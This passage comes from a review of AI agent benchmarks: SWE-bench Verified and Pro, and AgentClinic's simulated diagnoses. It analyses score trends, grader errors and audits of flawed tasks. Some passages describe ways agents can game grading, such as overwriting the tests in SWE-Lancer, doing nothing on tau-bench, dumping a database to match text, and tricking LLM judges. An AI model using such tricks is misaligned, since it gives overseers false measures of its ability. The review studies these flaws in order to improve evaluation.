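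All the open-source projects use "copyleft" licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected this to discourage AI companies from training on the code, but a licence is only a legal deterrent, and anyone can still download the public repositories.

For Pro, Deng and colleagues also had people rewrite vague issues instead of discarding them, and add a list of requirements based on the tests. In one task, the agent must add Google Books as a source of information for Open Library, an online book catalogue. The requirements give the exact name of a function the agent must write, because working code with a different function name could fail the tests.

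GPT-5 resolved 25.9% of the public tasks when given the added requirements and function names, compared with 8.4% when given the problem statement alone. Deng and colleagues attribute the difference to tests that reject valid alternative solutions. That probably explains much of it, but the requirements also tell the agent what to build, so they may make the task easier as well as the grading fairer.

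### How the scores rose

| Date | Benchmark | System | Resolve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | SWE-bench | Claude 2, with file search and one reply | 1.96% |
| 2024 | SWE-bench | SWE-agent | 12.5% |
| August 2025 | Verified | Best reported | 74.9% |
| February 2026 | Verified | Best reported | 80.9% |
| June 2026 | Verified | Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% |
| September 2025 | Pro, public set | GPT-5, with tight limits | 23.3% |
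| June 2026 | Pro, public set | Claude Mythos 5 | 80.3% |

The rise from 1.96% to 95.5% reflects much better models, but also changes to the benchmark and how it was run. The first figure is for a model that wrote a single reply to each task, when many of the tasks were unclear, and the last is for an agent working on a cleaned-up subset. SWE-agent, an early scaffold that let a model search and edit the repository, accounts for one of the increases in between.

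Progress within Verified is easier to interpret. From February to June 2026, the resolve rate rose from 80.9% to 95.5%, reducing the number of unresolved tasks from about 96 to about 23. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) tracks progress with the odds of success, s/(1−s), where s is the resolve rate. By this measure, the improvement was fivefold, from 4.2 to 21.2. The paper's fitted trend shows the odds growing about 5.8-fold a year between October 2024 and July 2026. The paper also cites independent tests that put the best scores at 96–97%. It is uncertain how much of the late improvement reflects better engineering, because OpenAI found faulty tests and signs that models had seen the solutions.

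OpenAI describes a rise from 23.3% to 80.3% on Pro's public set in eight months, but the starting point makes the rise look steeper than it was. Deng and colleagues obtained the 23.3% with GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting, and stopped each attempt at 50 turns or $2. At the high setting, GPT-5 scored 25.9% under those limits. It scored 41.8% on Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard, which allowed 250 turns and had no spending cap. The best model in the original paper's main results, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 43.6%. Measured from that score, the rise is about 37 percentage points instead of 57, which is still very fast.

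The 80.3% comes from Anthropic's own tests, and so do the scores R&D World lists for Claude Fable 5 (80.0%) and Claude Opus 4.8 (69.2%). In October 2026, Scale's leaderboard included none of these three models, and its top score was 61.5%, for Muse Spark 1.1.

Figures from different companies are also hard to compare. OpenAI reported 57.7% on SWE-Bench Pro for GPT-5.4, and Anthropic reported 53.4% for Claude Opus 4.6. When the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* ran models in one simple scaffold, Opus 4.6 scored higher, with 56.7% to GPT-5.4's 50.5%.

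The models that Deng and colleagues tested did worse on the commercial set. Claude Opus 4.1 resolved 22.7% of the public tasks but 17.8% of the commercial ones. The private code may be more difficult, or the model may have been trained on less code like it.

### Do laboratories still report it?

OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026, 18 months after releasing the benchmark, and recommended Pro instead. In July it withdrew that recommendation after estimating that about 30% of Pro's tasks were broken.

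Not all other developers followed. According to *Vibe Coding*, a review from August 2026, Anthropic still published a Verified score on the day it released a model, while the other laboratories largely did not. The developers of Intern-S2-Preview, a model for scientific work, reported results on Pro and Multilingual the same month.

Some developers of coding models now leave SWE-bench out of their main comparisons. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (24 November 2026) compares eight models on five benchmarks, none of them a version of SWE-bench. Scores on one of the five, FrontierCode 2.0, ranged from 19.9% to 47.3%, which is wide enough to tell the models apart.

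## How does AgentClinic measure clinical skill?

Medical tests for language models long supplied the relevant information up front, much as SWE-bench gives the agent a written issue and all the code. MedQA, one of the most widely used, takes multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. A typical question describes a patient's history, symptoms and test results in one paragraph, and the model picks an answer. The best scores on its US questions rose from 38.1% in September 2021 to 90.2% in November 2023, above the human passing mark of 60%.

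Doctors have to get information about a patient's illness by asking questions and ordering tests. Medical schools assess this skill in a separate exam, the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), where students question actors trained to present a particular illness. *AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2024) turned this kind of exam into an agent benchmark, with language models in place of the actors.

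### Four roles

Each case involves four roles, all played by language models. Each model sees only its own part of the case.

| Role | What the model knows | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | A one-sentence objective | Asks questions, orders tests and gives a diagnosis |
| Patient | The history, symptoms and lifestyle | Answers the doctor in one to three sentences |
| Measurement | Examination findings and test results | Returns the results that the doctor requests |
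| Moderator | The correct diagnosis | Decides whether the doctor's diagnosis matches it |

The doctor is the agent being tested. The patient and measurement models make up its environment, and the moderator is an LLM judge that may reply only "Yes" or "No". In the main experiments, GPT-4 filled these other three roles, so every doctor model worked under the same conditions.

The doctor model writes ordinary dialogue apart from two commands. "Request Test", followed by the name of a test, goes to the measurement model. "Diagnosis Ready", followed by the name of a disease, ends the case. The doctor has 20 turns, and each question or test request uses one. The patient model isn't given the diagnosis, and its instructions tell it to describe symptoms only when the doctor asks.

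### One case, from complaint to verdict

The paper's appendix includes the script for a case of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. The doctor model starts with only the information that the patient has chest pain and shortness of breath.

The patient is a 45-year-old man whose symptoms began suddenly that morning while he was walking his dog. By asking the patient model about the pain, the doctor can learn that it feels like tightness across the chest and improves when the patient sits down. Further questions can reveal that he takes medicine for high blood pressure and high cholesterol, and has smoked half a pack of cigarettes a day for 20 years. He has no cough, fever or swelling in his legs.

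These answers could fit a heart attack as well as a clot, so a competent doctor would order tests. The electrocardiogram, which records the heart's electrical activity, is normal, and the level of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, is normal too. Both make a heart attack less likely. The level of D-dimer, a substance left behind when clots break down, is high, which suggests a clot but doesn't prove it. If the doctor model then requests a CT scan of the lung arteries, the measurement model returns the diagnosis itself, an acute pulmonary embolism in the lower right lung.

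AgentClinic's accuracy is the share of cases in which a moderator replies "Yes" to the doctor model's diagnosis. Schmidgall and colleagues explain the need for a moderator with the example of a doctor model that concludes "PE" is the most reasonable diagnosis when the script has "Pulmonary Embolism". A string match would reject this answer, but the moderator should recognise the abbreviation and accept it.

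The moderator judges only the final diagnosis. A doctor model that guessed pulmonary embolism after one question would get the same mark as one that first ruled out a heart attack.

The script also limits which tests are useful. The measurement model's instructions allow it to return "Normal Readings" when a requested test isn't in its data. This script doesn't include a ventilation–perfusion scan, another established test for pulmonary embolism, which compares air flow and blood flow in the lungs. A doctor model that ordered the scan might get a normal result and wrongly rule out the clot. This would be a failure of task validity, because a sensible decision would lead the agent away from the right answer.

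*ClinVerse* (2026), which describes a newer simulated clinic, criticises AgentClinic for relying on predefined findings. ClinVerse uses a model to predict the results of tests missing from a patient's record, so the agent can order a wider range of tests, but some of the results it gets are predictions instead of observations.

### Where the cases come from

| Set | Source | Cases |
|---|---|---|
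| MedQA | US licensing-exam questions | 215 |
| MIMIC-IV | Anonymised hospital records | 200 |
| NEJM | Case challenges with images from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 120 |
| Specialist | Exam questions from nine medical specialties | 260 |
| Multilingual | MedQA cases in seven languages | 749 |

GPT-4 wrote the scripts for the first two sets by sorting the information in each question or record into a structured file, with separate fields for the four roles. Schmidgall and colleagues then checked every case by hand. GPT-4 also translated the multilingual cases, and native speakers corrected the translations. GPT-4 was later tested on cases it had helped to write, as it was on AgentBench's operating-system tasks.

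The hospital cases are real but not typical of the database they come from. About 34,000 of its 40,000 patients had more than one diagnosis, and some had hundreds. AgentClinic requires a single correct answer, so it uses the first 200 of the roughly 6,000 patients with only one diagnosis. This simplifies grading but excludes patients whose illnesses overlap or complicate each other.

The journal's case challenges are diagnostic puzzles based on real patients, with answers confirmed by pathology. Readers choose from a list of possible answers. The doctor model gets an image, such as an X-ray or a photograph of a rash, but no list.

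### The results in 2024

The table shows the percentage of cases that each doctor model diagnosed correctly.

| Doctor model | Exam-based cases | Hospital records |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.1 | 42.9 |
| GPT-4 | 51.6 | 34.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 37.1 | 29.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 36.6 | 27.5 |
| GPT-4o | 34.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 19.0 | 8.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.5 | 13.5 |

Every model except Llama 2 did worse on the hospital records. The experiments don't isolate the reason, but the hospital cases give the doctor model much more data to interpret. In one sample dialogue, a single blood count returns 13 values.

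Having to request the image, rather than receiving it at the start, lowered scores on the image cases only slightly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 37.2% to 35.4%, and GPT-4's from 27.7% to 25.4%. An appendix says that o1-preview, an early reasoning model, "dramatically outperforms all models" on the exam-based cases, but gives its score only as the placeholder "XX".

Schmidgall and colleagues also compared the models' scores on the exam-based cases with those on MedQA's multiple-choice questions. The multiple-choice scores only weakly predicted the scores on the cases, and in the most extreme case a model's accuracy in the simulated clinic was less than a tenth of its multiple-choice accuracy. They relate this to evidence that licensing-exam results poorly predict how well junior doctors perform.

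The comparison shows that the two formats test different things, but not how much of the difficulty comes from gathering information. AgentClinic also removes the answer options, which makes a question harder even if the model has all the facts. On the image cases, 40% of GPT-4's wrong answers were not among the options that the journal gave its readers, so a multiple-choice test would have ruled them out. To separate the two effects, researchers could give the models the whole case but no options.

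### What else changes the score

Schmidgall and colleagues varied the turn limit, with GPT-4 as the doctor.

| Turns allowed | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses (%) | 25 | 38 | 52 | 48 | 43 |

Cutting the limit from 20 turns to 10 halved GPT-4's score, partly because the model sometimes ran out of turns before giving a diagnosis. This counts as a failure even if the model was close to the answer. The score therefore depends on how well a model plans its turns as well as on its medical reasoning. In the sample dialogue from the hospital cases, the doctor model proposes to "start with a basic blood test" after using 80% of its turns.

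GPT-4 also did worse with more than 20 turns, although it could have stopped earlier. Schmidgall and colleagues suggest that the longer conversations were harder for the model to process. If so, the best limit may differ for newer models, and a fixed limit of 20 could favour some models over others.

Accuracy also depended on which model played the patient. GPT-4 correctly diagnosed 52% of cases when another copy of GPT-4 played the patient, 48% with GPT-3.5 and 46% with Mixtral. In the dialogues, GPT-4 patients more often volunteered details that made the doctor's job easier, which may explain the difference. When asked about recent infections, for example, a GPT-4 patient replied that it had had two colds and a stomach bug, whereas a GPT-3.5 patient asked about muscle twitching or cramps only repeated the question as a denial.

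Schmidgall and colleagues offer a second explanation, that a model may have an advantage when it plays both doctor and patient. A GPT-3.5 doctor scored 38% with a GPT-4 patient and 37% with a GPT-3.5 patient, though the researchers expected a larger difference. This evidence is weak because chance could account for much of the pattern. One percentage point is about two cases out of 215, and the whole range from 46% to 52% is only about 13.

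The language of the consultation had a larger effect on some models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy ranged from 53.2% in English to 42.9% in Chinese, while GPT-4's fell from 40.2% to 11.2%. Some other results are hard to explain by medical or linguistic knowledge alone. GPT-3.5 scored 35.4% in Korean but 1.9% in Persian, and Llama 3 scored 21.4% in English but zero in Spanish. The doctor model also had to write its commands in the language of the consultation, so some of these failures may be formatting errors.

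GPT-4 scored 51.6% on exam-based cases in English in the main results but only 40.2% in the language experiments. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The language experiments may have used about half of the cases, since 749 cases in seven languages is 107 per language. But GPT-3.5 scored almost the same in both experiments, 36.3% and 36.6%, so GPT-4's lead over it was 15 percentage points in the main results and only 4 in the language experiments.

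### Notes that carry over between patients

Unlike a doctor, a language model normally learns nothing from one case to the next, so Schmidgall and colleagues gave the doctor model a notebook that persists between cases. After each case, the model receives the conversation, its own diagnosis and the correct one, and then rewrites its notes in at most 1,000 characters. The instructions forbid notes about particular diseases and call for general lessons, such as asking more descriptive questions when patients are vague.

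The table compares the notebook with two of the other additions that AgentClinic tested. The first is a prompt that tells the model to reason step by step, and the second lets the model search the internet for medical information. All figures are percentages of correct diagnoses.

| Doctor model | No addition | Step-by-step prompt | Internet search | Notebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.2 | 48.1 | 52.4 | 56.1 |
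| GPT-4 | 40.2 | 40.3 | 43.9 | 43.2 |
| GPT-4o | 35.5 | 39.3 | 29.9 | 43.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 36.3 | 31.2 | 28.1 | 28.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 21.4 | 35.5 | 25.2 | 41.1 |

The notebook raised Llama 3's score by 92% in relative terms. However, the step-by-step prompt alone raised the score to 35.5%, and a prompt to reflect on its reasoning raised it to 40.1%, though neither gave the model any memory of earlier patients. Most of the notebook's benefit for Llama 3 may therefore have come from extra guidance on how to approach a case rather than from the experience it recorded.

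The step-by-step prompt also includes two reminders to use the phrase "Diagnosis Ready". If Llama 3 had often failed to give its diagnosis in the required form, these reminders could have raised its score without improving its reasoning.

The same additions harmed other models. GPT-3.5 did worse with all of them, and with the notebook it fell from well ahead of Llama 3 to well behind it. A doctor model's rank on AgentClinic therefore depends partly on how well it works with a particular scaffold.

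### Simulated bias

AgentClinic can also add two kinds of bias to the instructions of the doctor or the patient. Cognitive biases are reasoning errors, such as expecting cancer because a recent patient with similar symptoms had it. Implicit biases are attitudes towards groups of people, such as distrust of someone because of their race, gender or education.

Mixtral's accuracy fell from 37% to 29% when the doctor had a cognitive bias. It tended to stick to a recent diagnosis and ignore symptoms the patient mentioned later. GPT-4's accuracy fell less, by 1.5 percentage points on average and 4 at most.

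But GPT-4's smaller drop doesn't show that it is less biased. GPT-4 explicitly refused to follow the instruction in 25 of 215 dialogues that tested gender bias, and Schmidgall and colleagues note that a model may refuse to act out a bias and still have biases. The experiment measures what happens when a model is told to be biased, not how it treats patients without that instruction.

After each consultation, the patient model also rated, from 1 to 10, its confidence in the diagnosis, its willingness to follow the treatment and its willingness to return to the doctor. These ratings changed much more than accuracy did. When the patient was convinced from online research that it had cancer, its confidence in the doctor fell by 4.7 points. Patients told to distrust a doctor from a low-ranked medical school gave low ratings on all three, and one gave a 2 and cited the medical school.

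Multiple-choice tests do not measure a patient's trust. However, the results are partly circular because these patient models were instructed to distrust the doctor, and their low ratings may show only that they followed those instructions. Schmidgall and colleagues caution that the ratings may not reflect how real patients would respond.

### How realistic are the consultations?

Three people with medical degrees read 20 dialogues and rated them from 1 to 10, where 5 meant "semi-realistic" and 10 "very realistic". These are the average ratings:

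| What they rated | Average |
|---|---|
| Realism of the patient | 6.7 |
| Realism of the test results | 6.3 |
| Realism of the doctor | 6.2 |
| Empathy of the doctor | 5.8 |

The raters found that the patients were too wordy and repeated the doctor's questions unnecessarily. The doctors made basic errors, focused too much on one possible diagnosis and went straight to the symptoms without a welcoming question. Test results were sometimes incomplete. In one case, the measurement model returned only two values for a full blood count and left out the clotting factors the doctor had requested.

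This last problem affects the score as well as the realism, because a doctor model can't use a result it never receives. The ratings are harder to interpret. The raters knew they were reading a simulation and didn't rate any real consultations for comparison, so there is no way to tell how far 6.7 is from the rating a real patient would get.

### What AgentClinic leaves out

AgentClinic ends at the diagnosis, so the doctor model doesn't have to choose a treatment, monitor its effects or change it if it fails. *CP-Env* (2025) classes AgentClinic as a test of consultation and examinations, and describes a simulated hospital that covers the full course of care.

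Tests in AgentClinic use up turns but carry no other penalty, so a scan that exposes the patient to radiation is penalized no more than taking their temperature. *HealthAgentBench* (2026) mentions a different approach, MAI-DxO, which treats diagnosis as a series of decisions that each have a cost.

*HealthAgentBench* describes simulated consultations such as AgentClinic's as especially good at capturing clinical reasoning and communication, but its own tasks require agents to work directly with raw patient data. In AgentClinic, the measurement model finds the relevant result and reports it in a neat list, so the doctor model never has to search through a disorganised record.

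Success with simulated patients may also not carry over to real ones. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026), a review of the field, recommends treating benchmark results as evidence of what an agent can do under specified conditions, not as evidence that it is ready for clinical use.

### Newer models and saturation

AgentClinic is also part of *Medmarks*, a suite of 30 medical benchmarks. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) used the suite to test 61 models, and ran 12 of them on a group of open-ended benchmarks that includes AgentClinic.

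The suite's version adds reference examinations, instructions to prevent common mistakes, and regular reminders to the doctor model of how many turns remain. These changes should reduce failures unrelated to medicine, but new scores are not directly comparable with those from 2024. The number of cases in this version is uncertain, because the paper lists 107 while the code repository of MedARC, the research community behind the suite, lists 214.

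To rank the models, Warner and colleagues calculated a win rate. On each benchmark, this is the share of the other models that a model beats, with a tie counting as half a win. They then averaged the results, giving more weight to benchmarks with more cases:

overall win rate(m) = Σ log(N) × win rate(m) / Σ log(N)

Here N is the number of cases in each benchmark, and the sums run over all the benchmarks. AgentClinic, with 107 cases, has a little over half the weight of HealthBench, which has 5,000 medical conversations.

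GPT-5.2 had the highest overall win rate on the open-ended benchmarks, at 63.9%, followed by GPT-5.1 at 62.4% and Baichuan M3, a model trained for medicine, at 56.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 50.0%. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first on the suite's multiple-choice and other automatically checked tasks but only eighth of 12 on the open-ended ones, so good exam results still don't reliably predict performance on other medical tasks.

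AgentClinic accounts for less than a tenth of the total weight in these win rates, so a model could do well overall but poorly in the simulated clinic. The win rates also can't show whether AgentClinic is near saturation, because they would be the same whether the best model diagnosed 65% of the patients or 95%. Warner and colleagues name HealthBench and MedCaseReasoning, a set of diagnostic questions from published case reports, among the hardest open-ended benchmarks. They don't name AgentClinic, which is at most weak evidence that models have less room to improve on it.

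Even a high accuracy would be hard to interpret without knowing the highest score possible. Schmidgall and colleagues report no scores for human doctors on the same cases, and some cases may be impossible to solve. A physician who reviewed samples of MedQA for Warner and colleagues found questions that nobody could answer because they referred to a missing photograph or electrocardiogram. AgentClinic's exam-based cases also come from MedQA, although the manual checks may have removed any with this fault.

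## How often do the graders get it wrong?

A grader can accept a wrong solution (a *false pass*) or reject a correct one (a *false fail*). False passes raise an agent's score and false fails lower it, but the two don't simply cancel out.

Suppose that an agent really solves a share s of the tasks, and that the grader rejects a share f of right solutions and accepts a share p of wrong ones. Then:

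reported score = s(1 − f) + (1 − s)p

If a grader fails 10% of correct solutions (false fails) and passes 10% of incorrect ones (false passes), an agent that solves 80% of the tasks scores 74%, and one that solves 20% scores 26%. The gap between them shrinks from 60 points to 48. A perfect agent would score only 90%. False fails therefore matter most near the top of a leaderboard, and false passes matter most near the bottom.

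### Right answers that fail

OpenAI gives two examples of false fails from its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified. The first, pylint-4551, concerns pyreverse, a program that draws diagrams of Python code. A user complained that pyreverse ignored type hints, which specify what kind of value a variable should hold. The programmer who fixed this wrote a helper function called "get_annotation", and the new tests import it by name, but that name doesn't appear in the issue. An agent can make the diagrams show exactly what the user asked for and still fail, because the test file stops with an import error before it checks any diagram.

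The second, sympy-18199, comes from a mathematics library. One of its functions, nthroot_mod, finds numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. If a is a multiple of p, x = 0 is a solution, and a user noticed that the function left it out. The pull request that fixed this also fixed two other issues, and its tests cover all three, but the task description contains only the one about zero. OpenAI found that models often made the fix described and then failed the tests for the other two.

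OpenAI first called these "narrow" and "wide" tests, then renamed them "overly strict tests" and "underspecified prompts" in its later audit of SWE-Bench Pro. The name "underspecified prompts" places the fault in the task description rather than the grader, but the agent gets a false fail either way. This is another case where outcome validity and task validity are hard to separate.

### How many Verified tasks are unfair?

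For the February audit, OpenAI chose 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. Tests were too narrow in 35.5% and too broad in 18.8%, and 5.1% had other faults.

That makes about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of all 500. If the engineers were right, this is a lower bound, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362. Tasks that o3 solved reliably can't have impossible tests, but their tests could still reject a different correct solution or accept a wrong one.

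Most of these 82 tasks can be passed, although OpenAI says the flaws made them "extremely difficult or impossible". An agent that failed all 82 could score at most 83.6%, but Claude Mythos 5 later scored 95.5%, so it must have passed at least 59 of them. An agent can pass an unfair test by guessing what the test's author had in mind, or because the model saw the solution in training.

*What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), written for the research group Epoch AI, gave an earlier and lower estimate, that 5 to 10% of tasks are faulty. Brand and Denain examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the five best submissions had solved, and judged 14 invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 gives about 6% of the benchmark. Applying it also to tasks that only one or two of the five submissions had solved gives 10%.

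Most of the gap must come from how closely the reviewers looked and what they counted as a flaw, not from the difference between their samples. Brand and Denain looked only at tasks that every leading submission had failed, whereas OpenAI included tasks that o3 sometimes solved. Flaws should be more common in the first group, yet Brand and Denain found them in 35% of their sample and OpenAI in 59%. At Brand and Denain's rate, OpenAI would have counted 48 flawed tasks, or just under 10% of the benchmark. Brand and Denain were trying to be strict, and rejected one task because the issue mentioned negative hours and the tests also covered negative minutes. But OpenAI had at least six people look at each task.

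A third figure, from METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), is lower still. METR, which evaluates AI models, had project maintainers review 31 patches that the tests had rejected. The patches covered 27 issues from three of the 12 projects, and the maintainers found a false fail in only one of the 27. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval extends up to 19%, but even that is far below OpenAI's 59%.

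OpenAI's engineers looked for tests that would reject *some* correct solution, while METR's maintainers checked whether the tests had rejected a good patch that an agent actually wrote. A task with an unfair test therefore adds to OpenAI's count even if every agent's patch was wrong. METR also did not select for issues that a strong model kept failing, so more of the rejected patches in its sample were probably wrong.

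### Wrong answers that pass

None of these three figures includes false passes. To look for them, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, collected 11,041 patches that had passed the Verified tests, from the 30 highest-ranked agents at the end of 2025. They then used GPT-5 to write stricter tests, in two stages:

1. GPT-5 wrote tests for code that the fix affects but the original tests never run.
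2. It wrote deliberately faulty patches that still passed, and then tests to catch them.

The new tests rejected 2,184 of the patches, or 19.8%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

In one Django task, the agent has to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable. Environment variables must be text, so the gold patch converts the password to text first. The original test tries only a password that is already text, so twenty-five patches passed without the conversion, though they would fail if somebody set the password as a number. It is debatable whether this makes them wrong, because the issue, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention numeric passwords. OpenAI's engineers might therefore have called the new test too wide.

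Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests by hand and found the same problem on 53 of the 500 tasks, where some tests demanded details specific to the gold patch. They corrected those tests before calculating the 19.8% figure. Leaving out the 53 tasks altogether lowers it to 15.2%. They also examined 100 of the rejected patches and found that 47 had faulty logic and 35 handled the main case but missed others.

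UTBoost, an earlier project that also added tests, rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches, or about 1%. The number of false passes researchers find evidently depends on how thoroughly they check. But even UTBoost's small correction changed the rank of 24 of the 30 agents, because their scores were close together.

### Which way is SWE-Bench Pro wrong?

Yu and colleagues found a similar problem in SWE-Bench Pro, which was meant to be a fairer benchmark. On 150 Pro tasks, stricter tests lowered agents' scores by an average of 16.5 percentage points, compared with 14.6 on Verified. The Pro figure is somewhat inflated because they sampled only tasks that at least one agent had passed.

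OpenAI audited Pro's 731 public tasks in July 2026. An automated filter flagged 286 of them based on their instructions, their tests and some models' attempts. AI agents then investigated each flagged task by running its tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public tasks. In a second review, five software engineers judged each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI used these counts to estimate that about 30% of the tasks were broken, which led it to withdraw its recommendation of Pro.

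The two reviews differed most over tests that check too little. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 tasks); in the agent-assisted review, the figure was 4.1% (about 30). Even by the engineers' count, most broken tasks had a different main fault, such as a test that was too strict or a prompt that left out a requirement. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag, so OpenAI may have missed some broken tasks.

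An independent reviewer who used Claude to check 100 random Pro tasks concluded instead that the most common fault was leniency. One task, from the forum software NodeBB, asks the agent to let people register with an invitation and no email address, but the tests supply an email address every time. The reviewer also found a task with the opposite fault, from flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off. Its programmers had mistakenly made the "is not one of" operator behave like "is one of". The tests were written before they noticed, so a correct solution fails.

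Datacurve, a startup, found far more false fails than false passes. According to VentureBeat, it chose 30 Pro tasks at random, ran ten model set-ups three times on each, and had a language model judge whether the patches worked. By this measure, Pro's tests had a false-pass rate of 8.5% and a false-fail rate of 24%. Both figures seem to be shares of all attempts, since they add up to about the 32% overall error rate that VentureBeat also gives. If so, the agents' average score in this sample was about 15 points too low.

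These numbers call for caution. Datacurve was promoting its own rival benchmark, DeepSWE, and the verdicts came from a model. The sample is also smaller than it looks. All 30 attempts at a task are graded by the same tests, so seven or eight tasks with bad tests could account for the whole 24%.

Still, the audits contradict each other less than they seem to. The independent reviewer counted tasks, while Datacurve counted attempts. Lenient tests cause errors only on wrong patches and strict tests only on right ones, so if agents are usually right, a benchmark can have more lenient tests than strict ones and still produce more false fails. If about half of the attempts passed, Datacurve's false passes, which were 8.5% of all attempts, would be 17% of the passes, close to the 19.8% that Yu and colleagues found on Verified. Yu and colleagues looked only at patches that had passed, so they could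 not have found any false fails.

Sources disagree about how much of Pro is broken and whether its scores are too high or too low overall. Datacurve's figures suggest the scores are too low, but those figures depend on one model's judgement of 30 tasks.

### Flaws in other benchmarks

Other agent benchmarks have similar problems. Zhu and colleagues assessed ten benchmarks with their Agentic Benchmark Checklist, found validity flaws in most of them, and measured how much some of the flaws affected scores.

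| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Doing nothing counts as success if the request is impossible | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | Agents can overwrite the tests | An agent can score 100% without solving anything |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Tests vary the numbers but not the shape or memory layout of the data | Scores about 31 points too high |
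| WebArena (using websites) | Loose text matching and an unchecked LLM judge | Scores 1.4–5.2% too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Websites changed after the benchmark's release, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | One agent's score 28 points too low |

On the airline tasks, the agent that did nothing outscored a GPT-4o agent, which got 35%. Zhu and colleagues also found that an agent could reach 40% by printing the whole database, because some tasks are graded only on whether the right text appears somewhere in the reply.

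Four of these five flaws raise scores, whereas most of the flaws that OpenAI found in SWE-bench lower them. This may partly reflect how people search for flaws. False fails take much more work to prove, because someone has to produce a correct solution that the grader rejects, while a researcher can show that false passes are possible by writing an agent that makes no attempt at the task.

The largest survey of this kind, *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026), used Claude Opus 4.7 to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It reported major flaws in 25.7% of the tasks, with rates of 14.1% for coding and 41.5% for medicine. AgentClinic was not among the 17 medical benchmarks, but their flaw rate gives some reason to look closely at how AgentClinic grades answers.

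### When the grader is a language model

AgentClinic's moderator has an easier task than most LLM judges because it is given the correct diagnosis and only has to compare two names, so it may well be accurate. Some cases are harder, such as when the doctor model answers "pneumonia" but the correct diagnosis is a particular type, or when it lists three diseases including the right one. The three medically trained people who rated AgentClinic's dialogues scored their realism, not the moderator's verdicts, so their ratings don't show how accurate the moderator is.

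Results from other fields are mixed. Liu and colleagues found AgentBench's puzzle judge about as good as a person at scoring key points. Wang and colleagues cite research in which strong LLM judges agreed with people more than 80% of the time on open-ended conversations, and later work showing that the order and length of the answers can sway them. WebArena's judge accepts an empty reply as correct when the expected answer is "N/A". These results are weak evidence of how well LLM judges grade diagnoses, since their accuracy varies by subject, as Zhu and colleagues point out.

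Under their checklist, benchmark developers should show that a judge is accurate, gives consistent verdicts and agrees with people, and should design it so that agents can't easily trick it. For AgentClinic, doctors could mark a sample of final diagnoses, including plenty of near misses, without seeing the moderator's verdicts. The developers could also run the moderator several times on the same answers and check whether it accepts blank replies or long lists of diseases.

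They should then report false passes and false fails separately, because a single agreement figure can be misleading. The moderator marked Llama 2 correct on only 4.5% of the exam-based cases, so a judge that always replied "No" would agree with those verdicts 95.5% of the time.

Once developers know both error rates, they can correct a score by rearranging the earlier formula:

s = (reported score − p) / (1 − f − p)

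If the moderator wrongly rejected 5% of right diagnoses and wrongly accepted 5% of wrong ones, correcting for these errors would barely change GPT-4's score, from 51.6% to 51.8%. But Llama 2's score would fall from 4.5% to zero, because wrongly accepted diagnoses alone could account for all of it. The same moderator could therefore be accurate enough to score one model but not another.

### How well have the repairs worked?

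SWE-bench Verified was an attempt to fix SWE-bench through human review, but 18 months later OpenAI still found about 82 flawed tasks in it. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang et al., 2026) suggests two reasons why careful reviewers miss so much. People who know the intended solution tend not to notice what the instructions leave out, and a fault can also lie in a mismatch between two files that each look fine alone. For example, nine subject experts helped to review ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, yet one task asks for a list of drugs written in SMILES, a notation for chemical structures, while its grader looks for the drugs' ordinary names.

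Zhu and colleagues applied their checklist to CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit security holes in websites. In one type of attack, the agent makes the database pause and gets information from the delay. The grader gave credit whenever the pause command appeared in the database's log, even if the database had never run it. This flaw alone inflated scores by 32.5 percentage points, and fixing it along with a second flaw reduced the overestimate by 33 points.

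DeepSWE does not use borrowed tests. Epoch AI describes it as 113 original tasks set in 91 open-source projects, each with a hand-written grader that checks what the software does, not how the agent wrote it. Such a grader for pylint-4551 would check the finished diagram and ignore the name of the helper function. Datacurve's judge model assessed 30 DeepSWE tasks in the same way as the Pro tasks and found 0.3% false passes and 1.1% false fails.

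DeepSWE also separates models more clearly. In May 2026, scores ranged from 70% for GPT-5.5 to zero for Claude Haiku 4.5, which had scored 39% on Pro. The wider spread may come from the much bigger tasks rather than from better grading. DeepSWE's reference solutions add 668 lines on average, compared with 120 for Pro.

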